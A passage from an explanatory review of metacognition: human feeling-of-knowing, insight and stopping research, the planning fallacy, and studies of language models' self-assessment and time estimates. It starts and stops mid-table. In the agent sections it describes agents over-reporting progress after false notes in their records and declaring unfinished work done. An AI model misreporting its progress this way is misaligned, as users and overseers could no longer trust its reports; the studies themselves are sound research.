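| Strings recognized | 11.6% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 69.7% | 90.0% |

Koriat then separated right letters from wrong ones. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher feeling-of-knowing ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons. Recognition was lower for those trials in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in one. Direct access to the stored string does not explain why wrong letters were associated with a stronger feeling of knowing but a weaker memory.

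On two trials, students reported four wrong letters and gave ratings that averaged 90. In both cases, they had exactly reproduced the string from the previous trial.

The experiment doesn't show that wrong letters cause the feeling of knowing, because Koriat did not control which letters came to mind. The scoring rule also discouraged students from reporting letters they doubted, so they may have reported more letters on trials where they already felt confident. Even so, they were confident in wrong letters, so they could not reliably tell right letters from wrong ones.

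Koriat argues that people's ratings can predict recognition, even if people can't tell correct letters from wrong ones, because most of what comes to mind is right. In this experiment, 88.8% of the reported letters were correct. Within each student's trials, the total number of letters reported had an average correlation of .83 with the number of correct letters and .00 with the number of wrong ones, so the total was a good guide to memory.

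The feeling should therefore mislead people when most of what comes to mind is wrong. Koriat had found this in 1976 by asking people to match pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. Higher feeling-of-knowing ratings went with correct matches on the items that most people got right, but with incorrect matches on the items that most people got wrong. So even if a person's ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones on one set of questions, that doesn't show that the person can detect errors in general.

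The two cue-based explanations can both be right. People can sense familiarity within a fraction of a second, before they can do much searching, while Koriat's students gave their ratings after trying to recall the string. Koriat accepts that a question's familiarity may sometimes matter more for a first judgment. These experiments don't rule out some direct access as well, but they show that the feeling can change without any change in knowledge of the answer.

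### A yes/no score for language models

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the term for a model's judgment that it can answer a question, without implying any experience. They ask the model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two replies:

J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, J is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The model also answers the question, and the AUROC of J measures how well J predicts whether that answer is correct. Fu and colleagues include the questions that the model can answer, which Hart left out.

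To locate the judgment inside the model, they disturbed its representation of the question's subject, then restored the original internal state one layer at a time and checked when the yes/no judgment recovered. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work with GPT models had traced stored facts to layers about one-third of the way through.

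Fu and colleagues suggest that the model judges its knowledge after retrieving the facts. Their training results give some support for this. In the 7-billion-parameter model, learning facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while learning to judge its knowledge mainly changed the late ones. But the location of a signal doesn't show which information produced it, and the researchers caution that the location depends on the prompt and on how they intervene.

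They then trained seven models on new facts and tested the judgments again. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but AUROC fell in six:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
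| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

The evidence is weaker than the count of six suggests. The two smallest models were close to guessing from the start, so their discrimination could not fall much further. Three of the other falls are small, and the comparison was run only once, so we can't tell how much such figures vary by chance. The large fall in the 3B model is more convincing because it appeared again in a separate set of runs, where AUROC fell from 0.724 to 0.519.

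If a model's judgment came directly from its stored facts, it should have stayed accurate as those facts changed. But training can also disturb how a model answers yes/no questions, so a fall in AUROC doesn't show which cues the judgment uses. When the researchers then trained the judgment itself, AUROC rose above its original level in all seven models, and most of the gain in accuracy remained.

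A trained judgment can also become less accurate as the model learns new facts. Fu and colleagues gave the 7B model three rounds of new facts, using a gentler training method and a separately trained component for the judgment. When they left this component unchanged after the first round, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third, and its rate of "yes" judgments on questions the model got wrong rose from 46% to 75%. Retraining it each round kept AUROC near 0.80. A developer who calibrates a model's forecasts therefore needs to recheck them after each update.

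### Do the model's judgments follow cues?

Some of Fu and colleagues' tests resemble Koriat's. In one, they selected 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. The average J was 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. Across questions, the correlation between J and the consistency of the wrong answers was modest, at .24.

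In another test, they put a short text before each of 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the correct answer:

| Text before the question | Mean J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 43.6% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

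Incorrect sentences on the right topic produced the highest scores and the lowest accuracy. The average score exceeded accuracy by 19 percentage points with no added text and by 38 points with incorrect related sentences. Unrelated words lowered the score sharply, while accuracy rose slightly. This experiment is stronger than Koriat's in that the researchers controlled the misleading information.

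The results show that the score can respond to relevant but false information, as people's ratings seem to do, but not that the model forms its judgment as people do. Fu and colleagues trained this version of the model to predict whether its answers would be correct, and they state that this objective does not validate Koriat's account. They also cannot tell whether the training created the sensitivity to cues or preserved it, because they had no model without this training for comparison.

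Their tests on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, measure two different things. In the first, the 7B model wrote a solution. The researchers then showed it longer and longer portions of that solution, asking each time whether it could solve the problem. As the portions grew, the score became better at predicting the model's own final "yes" or "no". This shows that the judgment was settling, but a model can settle on a wrong judgment, much as a person's warmth can rise before a wrong answer.

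The second test, on 440 problems, did compare the score with correctness. AUROC was 0.60 with the question alone, 0.74 with three-quarters of the solution and 0.91 with all of it. These figures also come from the specially trained version. With the full solution, the model was assessing work that already existed, so the 0.91 is closer to a measure of final confidence than of a feeling of knowing.

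### What this predicts for an agent that rereads its record

When an agent reports its progress, much of the history the model reads is text the agent wrote. If its judgments are based on cues, the report should depend on what that text contains as well as on the state of the task. This is an inference from studies that used letter strings, arithmetic and trivia questions, which are far simpler than a run of several hours.

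Two coding agents may have the same unfixed bug in their programs, even though one has just started and the other has made ten failed attempts and written pages about the relevant files. The cue-based view predicts that the second agent will tend to report more progress, because its record contains more relevant material. A false note such as "the login problem is solved" should also make an agent report more progress later, especially if it repeats the note in each summary. A long stretch of unrelated output might make it report less, even though no work has been lost.

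The reports could still be accurate in most runs. If most of an agent's notes are correct, the amount of apparent progress in them will be a fair guide to real progress, as the number of letters was for Koriat's students. The reports should fail mainly in runs where an early mistake spreads through the notes. Outdated information can also mislead. An agent might treat a test result from before its latest change as current, much as two students reported the previous string.

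An agent's record also contains evidence against success, such as error messages, and a model may reason about that evidence instead of responding to the amount of text. Koriat makes a similar distinction for people, who can sometimes weigh the content of what they remember. Tool results come from the environment, so an agent that has just run a relevant test can report accurately without any special access to its own knowledge. On the cue-based view, its reports should be most reliable soon after a test and less reliable as the agent adds unchecked claims.

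## How people decide that a problem is solved

Once a possible answer comes to mind, a person has to decide whether to accept it, keep working or give up. Some answers are easy to check. Someone who thinks of "apple" as the word that goes with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" can try it with all three in a second or two. When there is no quick check, or people don't think to make one, they rely on how right the answer feels.

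### The first answer that comes to mind

The psychologist Valerie Thompson calls this impression the feeling of rightness. *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013) describes how Thompson and colleagues measured it. Participants gave their first answer, rated how right it felt, and then could reconsider it. When the rating was lower, they spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change the answer. Thompson proposes that a strong feeling of rightness leads people to keep their first answer, while a weak one leads them to think more slowly and deliberately.

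A well-known puzzle shows how people can wrongly decide that a problem is solved. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people quickly think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Adding the two prices is enough to reveal the mistake, but a person who already feels sure has little reason to do it.

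Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily an answer comes to mind. People tend to trust fluent answers, which is reasonable when they answer quickly because they know the subject. But Ackerman cites studies in which people were more confident in their quick answers even on problems where quick answers were no more accurate than slow ones.

Other researchers have changed fluency directly. *The Eureka Heuristic*, by Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, describes an experiment in which people saw an anagram followed by a proposed solution. They were more likely to judge the solution correct if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150. In another experiment, people were more likely to believe statements printed in high contrast. Neither the delay nor the contrast affects whether a solution or statement is correct, so fluency can raise confidence without raising accuracy.

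### Are sudden answers more often right?

An answer that arrives with an "Aha!" usually feels right too. In 2016, Salvi and colleagues ran four experiments, each with a different kind of puzzle, to test whether that feeling is justified. Otto describes them in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*. Participants had 15 or 16 seconds per puzzle. When they had an answer, they pressed a button, said it aloud, and reported whether it had come through insight or step-by-step analysis. The table combines Otto's figures with those that Strickland and colleagues compiled.

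| Puzzle | Insight answers correct | Analytic answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three words, find a fourth | 94% | 78% |
| Anagrams | 98% | 92% |
| Rebus puzzles (phrases shown as arrangements of words) | 79% | 63% |
| Scrambled pictures | 78% | 42% |

Insight answers were more accurate on all four. But the analytic answers may include more guesses, so this doesn't show that insight is a better way to solve problems. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, point out that a person who runs out of time and guesses will probably call the answer analytic. If the person gives no answer, the puzzle is left out of the comparison. Failed attempts can therefore lower the accuracy of analytic answers, but rarely that of insight answers.

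An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone answers 40 puzzles by insight and 40 by analysis, and gets 38 of each right (95%). The person then guesses on ten more, gets one right and labels all ten as analysis. Analysis now has 39 correct out of 50, or 78%, even though the two methods were equally accurate when the person wasn't guessing.

The timing of the errors suggests that some of them were guesses. On the word puzzles, 34% of answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late wrong answers were analytic. Comparing only early answers would test the two methods more fairly. The insight label still helps someone decide which answers to trust, even if it does so mainly by separating answers from guesses.

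The size of the advantage is a poor guide to how far to trust an insight, because insight answers can be twice as likely to be right as analytic ones and still be wrong most of the time. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle. On one of them, TriBond, 38% of insight answers were correct, compared with 19% of analytic ones.

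The matchstick study by Strickland and colleagues is weaker evidence against the accuracy advantage of Aha! answers than it first appears. Without a hint, participants were right on 76% of answers with an Aha! and 59% of the others. This 17-percentage-point gap is about as large as the one Salvi and colleagues found on three-word puzzles, but it comes from only 188 answers by 46 people and was not statistically significant. The results from participants who received a hint are more informative. They often reached the right answer without an Aha! on the problems the hint covered, so the lack of an Aha! was not a sign of error once people knew the method.

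### Insights that turn out to be wrong

In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) examined wrong answers, which earlier studies had usually discarded. Seventy students watched videos of magic tricks and tried to work out how the magician did them. They rated the strength of any Aha! experience from 0 to 100 and never learned whether they were right. They proposed 1,778 solutions, of which 37% were correct.

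Correct solutions had an average Aha! rating of 67, and wrong ones 52. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions were rated above the average for correct ones. If about half of the 654 correct solutions were also above that average, roughly 44% of the solutions with these high ratings would be right, only somewhat better than the 37% for all solutions. The ratings did distinguish right from wrong to some extent, but the tricks were so hard that even a highly rated solution was more likely wrong than right.

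A sudden jump in warmth doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Danek and Wiley note that in Metcalfe's 1986 study, warmth often rose gradually before wrong answers, but 52% of wrong answers still followed a sudden jump.

Aha! ratings are also partly confidence ratings. Danek and Wiley told students that an Aha! moment includes being fairly confident in a solution without checking it again, so it is unsurprising that certainty predicted the ratings. Certainty, pleasure and suddenness were the three factors that predicted them for both right and wrong solutions.

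In many laboratory puzzles, the right answer is easy to recognize, which makes it hard to separate certainty from correctness. Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau used riddles known as stumpers, which allow plausible wrong answers. In one, a truck with its headlights off is driving towards a brown cow on a country road. There is no moon and the streetlights are off, yet the driver easily sees the cow from afar. The answer is that it is daytime. Across two studies, people's certainty predicted their feeling of insight better than the correctness of their answers did.

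The link between insight and accuracy extends beyond classic insight puzzles. Danek and Wiley cite a 2016 study by Webb and colleagues, which used both insight and non-insight problems and also found that stronger Aha! feelings went with more accurate answers. The feeling is therefore some evidence that an answer is right on many tasks, but how much it should raise someone's trust in an answer depends on how hard the task is and how tempting its wrong answers are.

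### Creating a false insight

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) found a way to produce wrong answers that feel like insights. Their 150 students first studied ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams. One anagram was a lure, in which the researchers arranged the letters of "endanger" to look like "gardener".

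"Endanger" and "gardener" have the same letters, except that "endanger" has a second N where "gardener" has a second R. Checking letter by letter would have revealed the mistake. But the anagram disappeared as soon as students pressed a key to show that they had a solution, so they could only check against it before then.

Students gave a wrong answer with an Aha! on 37% of the lures, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. This was partly because they solved fewer lures correctly, so more trials could end in a false insight. But even among trials without a correct answer, students had a false insight on about 44% of lures, compared with 14% of anagrams of random words. The lures therefore made wrong answers both more common and more convincing.

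A second experiment, also with 150 people, separated the two parts of the trick. People had false insights on 24% of lures when they had studied related words and the letters also looked like the wrong answer. The rate was 12% with one part alone, 7% with the other alone, and 9% with neither. In both experiments, people rated false insights as slightly weaker than true ones. The average ratings in the first were 5.8 and 6.1 on a ten-point scale, a difference too small to help anyone judge a single answer.

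The feeling can also affect beliefs about something other than the answer. In a 2020 experiment by Laukkonen and colleagues, 300 people read statements with one scrambled word, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (Indiana Public Media, 2023). They tried to unscramble the word, then rated how true the whole statement was. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false, according to the abstract (reprinted in Lewis, 2020, *I Knew It*).

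Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the test with claims that are hard to prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. On a 12-point scale, participants rated the claims' truth at 7.2 on average when they had an Aha! moment and 6.4 when they did not. A second sample gave almost the same result.

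In that comparison, the researchers could not control who had an Aha!, so belief may have caused the Aha! rather than the other way round. Someone who already doubts free will, for example, may find "illusion" more easily. A further experiment randomly assigned people to see the claim either while they solved the anagram or ten seconds afterwards. Ratings averaged 6.9 in the first group and 6.0 in the second, the same as when people rated a claim before solving any anagram for it. This is better evidence that solving the anagram raised belief. But the two groups differed in both the delay and whether they saw the claim during the puzzle, so the experiment can't show that the feeling faded within ten seconds.

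### Why long effort can end in a doubtful answer

People are usually less confident in answers that take them longer. When no convincing answer comes quickly, they keep working, and sometimes they eventually give an answer they doubt. The simple theory that people choose a target level of confidence and work until they reach it cannot explain this. If it were true, people would be about equally confident in their quick and slow answers, and they would never stop working on a problem where they didn't reach the target.

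Ackerman's diminishing criterion model explains this with a target that falls over time:

1. The person begins with a high target and some initial confidence in a first idea.
2. If that confidence already meets the target, the person gives the answer.
3. Otherwise the person keeps working, and confidence tends to grow.
4. Meanwhile, the person becomes willing to accept a less certain answer.
5. The person stops when the rising confidence meets the falling target.

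*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes the model's second stopping rule, a time limit. People who reach the limit stop even if their confidence is still below the target, and either guess or give up.

In this invented example, the target confidence starts at 90% and falls by one percentage point per second, with a time limit of 70 seconds. If a person's confidence starts at s% and rises by g points per second, it reaches the target when s + gt = 90 − t, so the person answers after t = (90 − s) / (g + 1) seconds.

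| Problem | Starting confidence | Rise per second | Time of answer | Final confidence | Time needed with a fixed 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 2 points | 10 s | 80% | 15 s |
| Medium | 30% | 1 point | 30 s | 60% | 60 s |
| Hard | 10% | 0.25 points | 64 s | 26% | 320 s |
| No progress | 5% | 0 | stops at 70 s | 5% | never |

On the hard problem, confidence rises the whole time, from 10% to 26%. The person works more than six times as long as on the easy problem but ends up far less sure. After 64 seconds, they accept an answer at 26% confidence, which they would have rejected after ten seconds, when the target was still 80%.

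Ackerman tested the model in 2013 with 44 students and 30 three-word puzzles. The students rated their confidence three seconds after each puzzle appeared and every 15 seconds after that. Half could press a "don't know" button instead of answering. In this group, early ratings averaged 33% on the second-fastest quarter of answers, and the students kept working. On the slowest quarter, they gave their answers at an average confidence of 33%.

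These matching figures fit a falling target but don't measure it directly, because they come from different puzzles. A low rating after three seconds may also mean that the student had no answer yet, rather than one they had rejected. The "don't know" button provides stronger evidence. Nineteen of the 22 students used it, after an average of 57 seconds, compared with 29 seconds when they gave an answer. They were willing to give up on some puzzles, yet submitted answers they doubted on others.

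Such a compromise can be sensible when more work is unlikely to help, since an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right may be better than no answer. But someone who hears only the answer cannot tell whether the solver accepted it with 80% or 26% confidence. Long effort may also make the answer sound more reliable, when it is really a sign that the problem was hard.

The option to give up helps less when a wrong answer feels right. Ackerman's second experiment used 12 misleading problems, including the bat-and-ball and water-lily problems. Only six of the 20 students used the option to give up, although the group got 47% of the problems right. Ackerman's 2026 paper reports a similar result from 2014, in which participants gave up on only 7% of misleading problems, and about 35% of the answers they submitted were correct.

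The same paper adds a third stopping rule, which is that people give up when their confidence is below a certain level. In three experiments with 596 people, this level stayed about the same however long they had worked, even though the confidence they required to give an answer fell. In *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov also applied the model to real web searches, where people have to decide when they have searched enough.

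### When apparent progress keeps people on the wrong path

In 2001, MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed that people choose whichever move seems to bring them closest to the goal, and try a different approach only when their progress falls short of a criterion.

Their main example was the nine-dot puzzle. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to connect them all with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, but the puzzle can only be solved with lines that extend beyond it.

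According to the theory, solvers judge each line by comparing the number of new dots it crosses with a criterion, which is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. The table compares a typical failed attempt, which goes around the edge of the square, with a correct solution.

| Line | Dots left | Lines left | New dots needed | Failed attempt | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
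| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the first three lines, the two attempts cross the same number of dots, and both meet the criterion each time. The failure appears only on the last line. The solver has counted the dots correctly throughout, but can't tell from the count whether the remaining dots can be reached.

The theory predicts that people who plan several lines ahead will notice sooner that their approach won't work. Someone who can picture all four lines may see before drawing anything that the route around the edge will miss a dot, while someone who considers only the next line has no reason to change course until the fourth. People who notice early still have to think of drawing outside the square, but they have a reason to look for another approach while they still seem to be connecting enough dots.

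## How people and agents judge the time a task takes

When work lasts days or weeks, people often express their sense of progress as a finish date, such as "I'll be done by Friday." These dates tend to be too early, even when people know that their earlier projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy in 1979.

### Student projects

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. Each student gave a best estimate and two other dates, one assuming everything went as well as possible and one assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses arrived.

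| Forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in days | Students done by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 28.2 | 11% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 30% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 49% |

The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The best estimates were still informative, with a correlation of .77 between predicted and actual times. Like agent B in the first section, the students were too optimistic overall, but those who predicted later dates tended to finish later. Imagining the worst brought the average forecast closer to the truth, but individual forecasts were no more accurate because more of the predicted dates were now later than the actual ones.

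In another study, students predicted they would finish ordinary schoolwork in 5.8 days, but took 10.7. On average they were 74% certain of meeting their forecasts, but 37% of them did. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, so a wish to look good probably doesn't explain the bias.

Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while they made a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 7% concerned past projects and 3% concerned possible problems. To test whether more attention to the past would improve forecasts, the researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group made a forecast without prompting. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group also recalled this,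 but before making a forecast they worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

| | No recall | Recall only | Recall linked to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Students done by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

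Recalling past experience did not significantly change the students' forecasts. Linking that experience to the new task removed the bias but left the average error the same. One likely reason is that the students' usual finishing times were only weakly correlated (.19) with when they finished this assignment, so even relying on them fully would have helped little.

The tutorial took about an hour of work, but students took nearly a week to finish it. Their forecasts were therefore mostly about when they would get around to the work, rather than how long it would take. In a further study, people who predicted someone else's finishing time made the opposite error and overestimated it.

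*Backward planning* reports that later researchers have found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work tasks. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites evidence that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse.

### Software developers with and without AI

Professional programmers can also misjudge how much time a tool saves. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed,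 most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts were further off. Those in economics predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

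The developers did know which tasks were long. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at .64 on tasks where they could use AI and .59 on the others. They also seem to have tracked their hours reasonably well, because the measured slowdown comes from times they reported themselves. They misjudged how AI affected their speed, which they could not time directly because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks of varying length, split between the two conditions, which is too few to notice a 19% difference reliably. The researchers found it by pooling all the tasks and adjusting for their difficulty.

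The slowdown was measured with tools from February to June 2025 and is now out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out zero effect.

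Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps the missing developers and tasks most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger. The tools have probably gone from slowing such developers down to speeding them up, but the trial gives no firm figure for checking developers' current beliefs about the speed-up.

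Those beliefs have become much more optimistic. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found a median self-reported speed-up of 3×, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Part of the reported speed-up may come from quick but not very important tasks that people would not have done without AI, such as building a dashboard.

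METR (2026) also used a language model's judgment in place of the worker's. From 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff, the model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13× per person, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

A newer design avoids both self-reports and the choice of tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script with one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This pilot compared only the two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

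### Agents' estimates of their own running time

A language model has no built-in clock, and its speed depends on hardware and network delays that it cannot observe while it writes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested whether models can estimate their own running time. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked as agents on six programming tasks and estimated each task's duration before and after doing it. The table gives each estimate divided by the actual time, so values above 1× are overestimates.

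| Task | GPT-5: actual | Before | After | GPT-4o: actual | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | 53 s | 6.8× | 13× | 8 s | 11× | 1.2× |
| Debugging | 44 s | 9.5× | 6.8× | 12 s | 15× | 2.5× |
| Data analysis | 41 s | 5.9× | 4.4× | 616 s | 0.4× | 0.05× |
| Command-line tool | 75 s | 8.0× | 0.4× | 615 s | 0.8× | 0.05× |
| Code cleanup | 67 s | 7.1× | 28× | 609 s | 0.5× | 0.01× |
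| Test suite | 57 s | 26× | 4.8× | 611 s | 2.0× | 0.02× |

The individual results only partly support Garikaparthi's conclusions that the forecasts were off by a factor of five to ten and that the estimates made afterwards were worse. The five-to-ten range fits GPT-5 on five of the six tasks, but GPT-4o's forecasts were within a factor of 2.5 on its four long runs. Only GPT-4o did worse afterwards, with its typical error (the geometric mean of the factors) rising from about 3.6 to about 13. GPT-5's fell from about 9 to about 7.

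GPT-4o failed on its four long runs, which all ended just after ten minutes. If a time limit stopped them, their length is a poor measure of how long the tasks would have taken. GPT-5 succeeded every time but never worked for more than 75 seconds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about long tasks, and both models are now old.

A larger test used 68 tasks, each needing only a single response, and added the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's median forecast was about six times too long, but the models nearly always picked the longer of two random tasks correctly. Garikaparthi then selected 11 pairs in which the task labeled as harder took less time, and GPT-5 chose correctly on only two. GPT-5 seems to have judged by apparent difficulty, which usually works but fails on pairs like these. Koriat's students had relied on the number of letters they remembered in much the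 same way.

A newer and much larger test is better evidence about current agents. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they would take on 222 tasks, then measured how long the agents worked on the same tasks in separate runs with no time limit. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its developer's own coding software.

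| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average bias (geometric mean) | 1.3× | 3× | 1.4× |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

Although the medians were identical, the agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual running times. Sol's main error was a consistent overestimate, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove most of the bias. A similar correction wouldn't work for Fable, whose forecasts were nearly right on average but far too high on some tasks and far too low on others.

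Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe the overestimates as the reverse of the planning fallacy, but the two results aren't closely comparable. The students had other commitments and could put the work off, whereas an agent starts at once. An agent's running time also ends when it stops, even if the task is unfinished. If an agent correctly forecasts that a job needs 15 minutes but wrongly declares it done after six, the forecast counts as too high.

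Garikaparthi suggests that models give durations suited to humans because they learned about time from human text. This can't be the whole explanation for newer agents, because in a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 and Sol estimated that a skilled human would take three to four times longer than they would.

### Clocks, timestamps and records of past work

Agents estimate how long a finished task took much more accurately when they can see evidence of elapsed time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three newer agents how long their runs had taken on 23 tasks. With a tool that reported elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without the tool, they were still fairly accurate, because transcripts contain timestamps and the durations of commands. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38, and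 Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which may account for some of the increase.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those, estimates on the stripped transcripts were typically off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. A long transcript may offer other clues to running time, such as the number of actions. In a preliminary study with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, the number of visible events correlated with running time at .91.

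A clock also helps an agent stop on time, but stopping on time requires little knowledge of the task. When the instructions set a working time, Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of that time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable. Astra's typical error was a factor of 1.18, far smaller than in its forecasts. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then sat idle.

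Elapsed time also does not show how much of the work is done unless the forecast of the total is right. Sol's median forecast was 15 minutes and its median run was six, so a progress bar that divides elapsed time by forecast time would stand at 40% when the agent stopped. For the average thesis student, the same bar would reach 100% about three weeks before the thesis was finished.

Better forecasts need evidence about similar tasks. Garikaparthi recommends that developers log how long each type of task takes and use the log instead of the model's own estimate, but did not test this. In the closest experiment, GPT-5 was told how far off its estimate for one task had been. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2× on five earlier tasks to 2.3× on five new ones, but the new tasks may have been easier to estimate.

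The tutorial experiment suggests two checks for anyone who gives an agent such a log. The first is whether the agent uses it, since students who only recalled their past projects made the same optimistic forecasts as before. The second is whether past times predict new ones. An agent's log may predict new times better than a student's memory because it can hold exact running times for closely matching tasks, but it would need updating whenever the model, hardware or speed setting changes.

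## Coding agents' forecasts of success before, during and after the work

An agent that wrongly forecasts success can lead a user to accept a program that doesn't work, while one that misjudges its running time may still do the job well. Researchers often test forecasts of success on programming tasks because the outcome is easy to check. The agent's patch (its proposed change to the code) either passes a set of tests or fails.

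Kaddour and colleagues had agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. The three models were among the leading ones when the study appeared in February 2026, but newer models have since overtaken them.

The forecasts of each agent's success came from a second instance of the same model, not from the agent itself. This second instance could read files, search the code and look through the version history, but it could not run code or change anything. The researchers asked it for a forecast before the work, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, and after the work, with the finished patch applied to the code.

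The forecasts therefore resemble a colleague's review more than a warmth rating, in which people report on work they are doing themselves.

### Forecasts far above the success rate

The table shows each model's average forecast at each point and the share of tasks it solved. The last column of forecasts comes from prompting the reviewer to look for bugs.

| | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs | Actual success |
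|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
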